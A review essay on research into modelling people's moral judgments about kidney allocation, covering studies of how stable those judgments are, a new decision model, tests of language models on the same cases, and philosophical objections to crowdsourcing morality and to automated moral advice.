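In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the test with many more people. They recruited 1,410 participants for up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and analyzed the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The patients differed in eight features: child dependents, years of life gained, drinks per day, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

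The six repeated cases varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, one feature favored one patient and seven favored the other. In two more, two features favored each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favored each patient.

Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that differ from that person's usual answer. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten has an instability of 20%. The measure cannot exceed 50%, and a person who answered at random would average about 38% over ten showings. It also makes people look steadier than a simple retest would. Two answers drawn at random from the ten that included eight choices of patient A would differ 36% of the time.

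Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across cases and was higher for cases with more tradeoffs. It was also higher when people considered more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer.

Model instability is the extent to which models fitted to one person's answers on different days disagree in their predictions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which gives each feature a weight, to every session and applied the models to 10,000 random comparisons. They then corrected the agreement between two models for chance:

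stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, the stability is 0.6. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some disagreement comes from estimating eight weights from 60 answers. The correction for chance does not remove it, so model instability alone does not prove that a person's values changed.

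The researchers divided the participants at the median of each measure. The largest groups were the 147 people who were stable on both and the 153 who were unstable on both. They trained a neural network on each person's answers and tested it on answers it had not seen. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but that model did worse in every group. Part of the 16-point gap is unavoidable, since even a perfect model of someone who wavers will often miss that person's next answer. But for the least stable group, the error rate also tended to rise as more questions passed after training, which suggests that random slips at a steady rate were not the only cause.

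An AI system built on such answers should presumably adopt changes that come from reconsidering and ignore those that come from fatigue, but choices alone don't show which has happened. Suppose a woman weighs five features in her first session but by her fourth session considers only years of life gained. She may have decided that the other four features are unfair to count, or she may have found a shortcut through a dull task, and she would choose the same patients either way. The order of her answers helps a little, because a lasting change looks less like random mistakes than switching back and forth does, but a shortcut can last too.

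In both groups with stable answers, the models came to rely on fewer features over time. The authors suggest both fatigue and a maturing view as explanations, and conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients over a period of days, so the study doesn't show how much doctors' judgments change, or how much anyone's change over years.

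### How people say they decide

The group had already begun to collect people's reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), the researchers interviewed 20 members of the US public in 2024. They asked each person to imagine helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys, then to think aloud about three pairs of patients.

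Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because whether one child or two lost a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Some counted time on the waiting list only from about five years on, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. For others, the importance of one feature depended on another. For example, dependents mattered only if the patient was young, because the children were then probably young too.

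In hard cases, some people gave each patient points and others fell back on a single feature. In one such case, a participant chose the patient who would gain more years of life, while another thought the pros and cons canceled out and chose the one who had waited longer. Most participants liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, but could say only which weights were larger.

Four people changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant but then used them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, some because they wanted more information about the patients.

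Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and one of them hoped a computer would take away the guilt of deciding. But 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently.

Keswani and colleagues take the interviews as evidence against linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add the results. In such a model, a second child always adds as much as the first, and the weight of dependents cannot vary with the patient's age. However, people's explanations may not match what drives their choices, and the study had too few comparisons per person to check. The group's next paper also found that linear models predict people's choices well.

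### A model with a step for each feature

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build what the interviewees had described into a model. It works in two stages. It first transforms each feature by a rule learned for that person, and then adds up the results for each patient and compares the totals. If *A*<sub>i</sub> and *B*<sub>i</sub> are the two patients' values on feature *i*, and *h*<sub>i</sub> is the person's rule for that feature, then

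P(A over B) = σ( Σ<sub>i</sub> [*h*<sub>i</sub>(*A*<sub>i</sub>) − *h*<sub>i</sub>(*B*<sub>i</sub>)] ), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*u*</sup>).

The function σ turns the difference between the totals into a probability, with a difference of zero giving 50%. This is still the Bradley-Terry formula, with each patient's score equal to *e* raised to the patient's total. If every *h*<sub>i</sub> multiplies its feature by a weight, the model is ordinary logistic regression. But *h*<sub>i</sub> can also be a step function. For someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents, it could be 0 for no dependents and 1 for any other number. In an extended version, the rule for one feature can depend on the value of another.

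Cousins and colleagues prove that choices that meet four conditions must follow this general form, though not necessarily with this σ. The order in which the patients appear makes no difference. The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. Every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair. The effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each alone, a condition that the extended version relaxes. People sometimes break such rules, so they describe the conditions as an ideal of how a person would want to decide. The model also doesn't include a coin flip as an option.

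To test whether the method could recover known decision rules, the researchers simulated people who followed them. One simulated person gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents and a point to each who has waited more than six years. The simulation then adds random noise to the difference in points. Suppose patient A would gain more years and has waited seven, while patient B has two children and has waited three. A leads by two points to one, and with this amount of noise the simulated person chooses A about 84% of the time. The two-stage model recovered the jumps at the first dependent and after six years of waiting, whereas logistic regression could only fit straight lines through them.

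The real data came from 15 participants in one of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues and 40 in the other. The table gives the average share of unseen choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Additive model with a curve for each feature | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
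| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The model improves on logistic regression by at most one percentage point on real people. It improves by four points on simulated people, but the researchers had given them the kinds of rules the model was designed to find, and an existing additive model scored within a point of it.

The main benefit Cousins and colleagues claim for their model is a readable account of how a person decides. In the model of one real participant, any number of dependents counted about the same, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Its accuracy for this person was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for logistic regression. A doctor could check such an account more easily than a neural network's. But when two models predict a person's choices equally well, those choices give little reason to think that the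 more detailed model describes how the person actually decided. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to test whether people understand and trust these accounts.

### Language models in the same cases

A language model can answer the survey questions without any of this fitting. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave the team's earlier cases to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all nine. Dickerson had worked on the 2020 study and the indecision study.

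The models agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better choice, but often disagreed when people were divided. On the eight profiles from 2020, every model ranked the same two profiles highest and the same two lowest as the human participants did. Among the middle four, many models put drinking ahead of age, the reverse of the human order. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of anything else. On the contested cases from Boerstler and colleagues, the models gave more weight than people did to expected working hours, which most interviewees had wanted to ignore.

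The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 comparisons, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of each model's answers. This compares many people with one model asked many times, so much of the human variation is disagreement between people rather than individuals changing their answers. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use a single system repeatedly, and that its answers would hide the disagreement. The models rarely chose a coin flip when offered one, even after the researchers reworded the option as a request for more information.

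Further training helped in part. The researchers trained four smaller open models on 3,960 answers from the indecision study and tested them on the same people's remaining answers. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% correct when it had to choose a patient, which made it about as accurate as a simple decision tree trained on the same answers. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped.

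## Using corrected judgments as advice, and the objections to crowdsourcing morality

A model that accurately predicts a person's moral judgments will also predict that person's mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose removing the mistakes and offering the result as advice. They begin with a story a transplant surgeon told them. A call woke him at 3 a.m. with the news that a kidney donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. A hospital ethics committee has more time, but its members often meet too briefly to hear everyone out, and their values may differ from those of the public that pays for the hospital.

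### From raw judgments to corrected ones

The method starts much as the kidney study did, by asking people which features should and should not count. The researchers then edit the list, add features that philosophers have proposed, and show it to new participants, repeating this if necessary. They end up with three lists: features people see as relevant, those they see as irrelevant, and those they disagree about. In early surveys, the vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth, and almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents. The researchers then build a model of each participant from that person's choices between patients.

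The 2021 paper adds the idea of correcting people's judgments, which means adjusting them for mistakes, such as ignorance or bias, that the people themselves would accept as mistakes. The US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall set the precedent in the 1970s, when he wrote that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to make the same kind of prediction about kidney allocation, and they suggest a way to measure each source of error.

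To test for ignorance, the researchers would give participants different amounts of information about a case. If people's answers change when they learn more, their original answers depended on not having that information. To test for confusion, the researchers would vary the number of features. Someone who cares a great deal about drinking when each patient has nine features, but not when each has three, may have been overwhelmed. To address bias, they would leave race out of the descriptions, as the kidney study did, and then check whether Black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney. This check requires someone to keep the racial data that the decision model must not use.

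Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tested all of these ideas. If the corrections worked, the model would approximate what philosophers call an ideal observer, someone fully informed, rational and impartial. The authors treat the ideal observer's verdict only as evidence of what is right. They call the method Artificial Improved Democracy because it starts from public opinion and tries to improve on it.

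### When the committee and the model disagree

Suppose the surgeon at 3 a.m. favors patient A, but a model trained on hundreds of his earlier choices predicts that he would choose patient B if he were rested and informed. He then has a reason to stop, review what he knows about both patients, and perhaps call a colleague. If the model had also predicted A, he could have been more confident, but he would still have made the decision himself.

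Sinnott-Armstrong described a version for committees in an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation. In his example, a committee has one hour to decide ten cases. Its members give provisional answers in advance, and the computer compares them with what the committee's past values imply. If two answers don't match, the members can spend half an hour on each of those cases instead of six minutes on each of the ten. They may conclude that they overlooked something, or that the computer was wrong, in which case their answer becomes new training data.

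Some of the disagreements would be false alarms. In the team's later tests, the best models predicted about 90% of a person's choices, so such a model would disagree with that person in about one case in ten even if the person made no mistakes. Cases where the committee and the model agree are a bigger problem, because the committee would hardly discuss them. Suppose the committee and the model each get 15% of two-patient cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 2% of the time. If the model has learned the committee's errors, both are wrong 15% of the time and the computer flags none of these errors. The value of the advice therefore depends on the corrections, which are the least tested part of the method. In the same interview, Sinnott-Armstrong said that an early demonstration without those corrections had predicted people's choices better than chance "but not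 as well as we would have hoped".

### The book and the "moral GPS"

Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer presented these ideas to a general audience in *Moral AI: And How We Get There*, which Pelican Books published in February 2024. Most of the book explains what AI is and discusses safety, privacy, algorithmic bias, and who is responsible when a self-driving car kills someone. In Chapter 6, which asks whether AI can incorporate human morality, they argue for the hybrid method, much as the kidney study did. They add a worry about learning from examples alone, which is that some people find other people's moral views reprehensible. The discussion of the method, with kidneys as the example, takes up about 15 of the book's 236 pages. In the last chapter, they recommend that companies take codes of ethics seriously, stop failing fast where morality is at stake, and train everyone from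 engineers to executives to think about the moral effects of the systems they build.

Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, strongly recommended the book. The site's reviewers found the chapters on privacy, bias and responsibility thorough but familiar, and thought the authors were slightly too relaxed about the risk of catastrophe. Szczęch (2025) reviewed the book in *Sztuczna Inteligencja* for a Polish journal of theology and morality. The *Journal of Human Values* published a five-page *Book review* in May 2026.

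The program sometimes describes its goal as a "moral GPS". The comparison goes back at least to the 2021 paper, where Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that drivers often trust a GPS over their own instincts, and should, because they know they can get lost. They hoped people would accept moral help in the same way. Schaich Borg turned the comparison into a name, and her slides describe the team as developing "Moral GPSes". Users would train and correct their own model while they were calm and had time to think. Later, under pressure, they could see what they would probably say if they were rested. She mentions hiring and promotion as possible uses besides medicine.

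One weakness of the GPS comparison is that moral advice is harder to check than directions. A driver who follows bad directions ends up in the wrong place and knows it. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) note in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* that what counts as a good decision depends on the field. In diagnostic imaging, a good decision is to diagnose cancer if and only if the patient has it. A biopsy can check that diagnosis, but advice from a moral GPS can be checked only against more judgments from the same person or from other people.

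### A majority can be wrong

Averaging people's answers works well when the question has a factual answer. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to judge the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the makers of an AI system trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, calls it a category error to treat morality the same way. An average of moral judgments often reflects the majority view, and the majority may be prejudiced. In some parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on their answers could reproduce those views.

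The team's reply is that aggregation removes errors. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2017 that a combined system could be morally better than any individual because people's idiosyncratic mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". Conitzer (2023), in *Social Choice for Moral AI*, makes the same point with the phrase "voted out". The mathematics is an old result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If *n* judges (an odd number) are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance that the majority is right is

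P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

Majority voting amplifies the judges' individual tendency to be right or wrong. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

Shared bias makes majority votes less accurate even when each person is right more often than not. Suppose each of the 101 judges is right 65% of the time in 80% of cases, but a common prejudice reduces this to 40% in the other 20%. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority, however, is now right in only about 80% of cases, and adding a million more judges would not help, because the prejudice would mislead them in the same cases. The reply therefore works for slips and personal quirks but not for the prejudices of an era,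 which the critics had in mind.

The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which the critics deny or doubt. The founders disagree with each other about this. In the interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong said that moral beliefs have changed over the centuries but that morality probably has not, so he can speak of a majority being mistaken. Schaich Borg said that morality has no universal definition and that what matters in her work is what is moral to the person answering.

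### Minorities and skewed samples

The largest survey of this type is the Moral Machine, an MIT Media Lab website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should kill. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues used 18 million answers from 1.3 million people to build a system that could decide such cases. But even a sample this large can be unrepresentative when people choose whether to take part, and the kidney study's few hundred online workers were not representative either.

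Even a perfect sample would leave the problem of how to combine the answers. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine Noothigattu and colleagues' proposal to average everyone's weights. They imagine a population of two groups, each with uniform views, and ask how often the minority gets its way when the two disagree. The table applies their formulas to a 30% minority, which one might expect to win 30% of the disputes, and adds two other ways of combining views.

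| How often the groups agree | Minority's wins with averaged weights | With a majority vote on each case | With the weights of one person drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 28% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 26% | 0% | 30% |
| 17% | 13% | 0% | 30% |

Under averaging, the minority loses most when its views differ most from the majority's, which is when it has the most at stake. It does even worse if people answer strategically, because the majority can exaggerate its views just enough to cancel the minority's influence. Whenever the game has a stable outcome (a pure-strategy equilibrium), the majority wins every dispute. A random draw is proportionally fair and gives nobody a reason to lie, but economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance.

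Feffer and his co-authors cite the kidney study as related work but do not analyze it. That study pooled people's choices instead of averaging their weights, so the percentages do not apply to it. But the majority-vote column fits the team's 2017 proposal to combine models of individual people by voting, and the last column is close to Freedman's later algorithm.

Even three honest people's judgments can be hard to combine. In an example from Conitzer, three voters compare how bad it is to produce a bag of trash, burn a gallon of gasoline or clear a square meter of forest. Their median answers are that one bag is as bad as two gallons and one gallon is as bad as 200 square meters, which implies that one bag is as bad as 400 square meters. But when they compare trash and forest directly, the median answer is 300. The group's answers are inconsistent even though each voter's answers are consistent.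 Conitzer and his co-authors found a rule that avoids the contradiction, but someone still has to decide that it is the right rule.

His general answer is that such choices should be made openly, with the help of social choice theory. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Conitzer and others, applies this to language models and discusses which people should give feedback, what kind, and how developers should combine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work, including proofs that some alignment methods violate basic standards of fair aggregation. This work has made more progress in identifying bad rules than in agreeing on a good one. Heidari has since co-authored kidney studies with the team, so some of the criticism now comes from within it. Schaich Borg told her interviewer that she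 was "most nervous about" representing everyone's views properly.

The team can avoid the problem by giving each doctor advice based only on that doctor's own judgments. Then nobody is outvoted, but the patient's chances depend on which doctor is on duty.

### Refusing to rank lives

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes the Moral Machine as an online "game", which philosophers dislike partly because of its format. Visitors must choose one of two outcomes in each question. A visitor who believes that a car should never choose between people by age or sex cannot say so, and whatever she clicks is treated as evidence of how much she values the young over the old. The format also doesn't record reasons or account for rights, such as a pedestrian's right not to be sacrificed for passengers who chose to get into the car.

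Some of these objections matter less for kidney allocation. Hospitals have their patients' records, whereas a self-driving car cannot detect whether the person on the sidewalk is, in Sinnott-Armstrong's words, "a criminal or a saint". Fatal dilemmas are rare on the road, but kidneys are always scarce, so every allocation rule favors some patients over others. Refusing to set priorities in a kidney exchange leaves the choice to the software, as the 2020 study showed.

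The complaint that participants cannot refuse to rank people does apply here. Someone may accept that only one patient can have the kidney and still think that a hospital has no right to compare patients' drinking or families. The team later added a coin flip option, which people often used, but it expresses this view poorly. Someone who thinks that the patient who has waited longest has a right to the next kidney wants neither a coin flip nor a comparison of merits. She can choose that patient every time, but the model will record a heavy weight on waiting time, which is not the same as a right. She can explain her view better in the team's open-ended questions about which features should not count, and in its later interviews, than she can in the Moral Machine.

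Sinnott-Armstrong rejects the charge that considering age treats people unequally. He says that one year of an 85-year-old's life is worth exactly as much as one year of a 25-year-old's, and that the younger person has more years left to lose. An objector can reply that he has chosen to count years instead of people, when the dispute is over which to count. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that different communities may settle this differently.

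### Leaning on the machine

Schaich Borg herself raised the worry that people who rely on such a system might stop exercising their own moral judgment and fail to notice when it is wrong. The danger is greatest when the advice is most useful, because a surgeon who is too tired to think clearly at 3 a.m. is also too tired to question the advice, especially if it is presented as his own corrected judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call such dangers "overblown" and say that the reduction in moral mistakes would outweigh them, but they offer no data on this.

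Recent evidence mostly points to the opposite problem. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that people seem reluctant to have AI make moral decisions. They doubt that it understands unusual situations, and they want someone to be accountable. Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys also wanted substantial human oversight. But survey answers about AI may not predict how a doctor responds to a recommendation already on the screen. Schaich Borg expected some people to find it easier to take criticism from a machine than from a colleague, and others to find it harder.

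The promise that a human will always decide is also hard to keep. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, gives seven reasons for letting AI make such decisions: speed, scale, complex optimization, better predictions of consequences, a transparent process, people's poor judgment in some circumstances, and cost. For each, he considers whether a human could check the result. There is no time to do so when a self-driving car is about to crash. When a system makes millions of small decisions, people can review a sample. When the aim is a clear policy protected from bribery and manipulation, letting people overrule the system partly defeats the purpose, so he suggests allowing it only when a supermajority of human judges agrees.

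Conitzer's example of complex optimization is kidney exchange. A computer could show a committee a few good sets of swaps and let it choose, but there are far too many possible sets to show them all, and choosing which few to show already requires moral priorities. A model that only advises therefore suits a surgeon or a committee choosing between two patients much better than it suits kidney exchange, the program's main test case. Conitzer warns against "naïvely" assuming that people can always be involved effectively.

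### Who decides what counts as a mistake

The deepest objection is that people's preferences are the wrong thing to measure. Researchers have used the Moral Machine data to infer how much people value saving a young person over an old one, or a woman over a man. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that this measures only what people prefer, whereas anyone designing a moral machine presumably wants to know whether it is moral. Similarly, a hospital's duties to patients come from law, medical ethics and its public role, and a survey showing that most people would rather help sober patients does not remove those duties.

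Corrected judgments are the team's best answer to the objections, because they are supposed to reflect what people would think at their best, not just what they happen to prefer. The strength of that answer depends on who does the correcting. Sinnott-Armstrong lets people set their own standard. He defines a bias as a factor that influences a person's decision even though that person thinks it should not. The computer then corrects people's judgments according to their own values, so the researchers do not have to impose theirs.

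Correcting a doctor's judgment works well when she forgot to check how urgently a patient needed a kidney, but it is harder when she would dispute the correction. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count favoritism toward friends and family as a bias, and they require an ideal observer to be impartial. But many doctors think they owe more to their own patients than to strangers, and the 2017 paper listed the doctor's role among the things that can matter morally. If a doctor stands by her loyalty to her patients, the researchers must either leave it in the model or overrule her own standard.

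The other corrections require similar choices. Someone has to decide which facts participants need before they count as informed. Explaining how heavy drinking affects a new kidney might push their answers in the opposite direction from explaining how addiction works. The authors admit that confusion can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable view that a feature matters only in certain combinations, and several of the team's interviewees said they think this way. The authors also list excessive emotion as a source of error, but Schaich Borg, asked whether reason is better than gut feeling, declined to rank them.

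The method avoids choosing between the big moral theories, since an ideal observer could care about consequences, duties or anything else. But it assumes that informed, rational and impartial people are the best guides to right and wrong, which is itself a claim from moral theory, as the authors acknowledge. Most people would probably accept this modest theory, but it settles fewer cases than a full one would.

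When asked whose morality a machine should follow, Sinnott-Armstrong said the "corrected views of the group", which would let North Carolina and California treat a patient's criminal record differently. He added that a state that never gave kidneys to African Americans would be "horrendous". Better information might change the minds of some people who supported such a policy. But if others knew the facts and still supported it, their racism would not be a bias by his definition, because they would not see it as a mistake. To rule out such a policy, he would need a limit that does not come from the group's own judgments, such as a law against discrimination.
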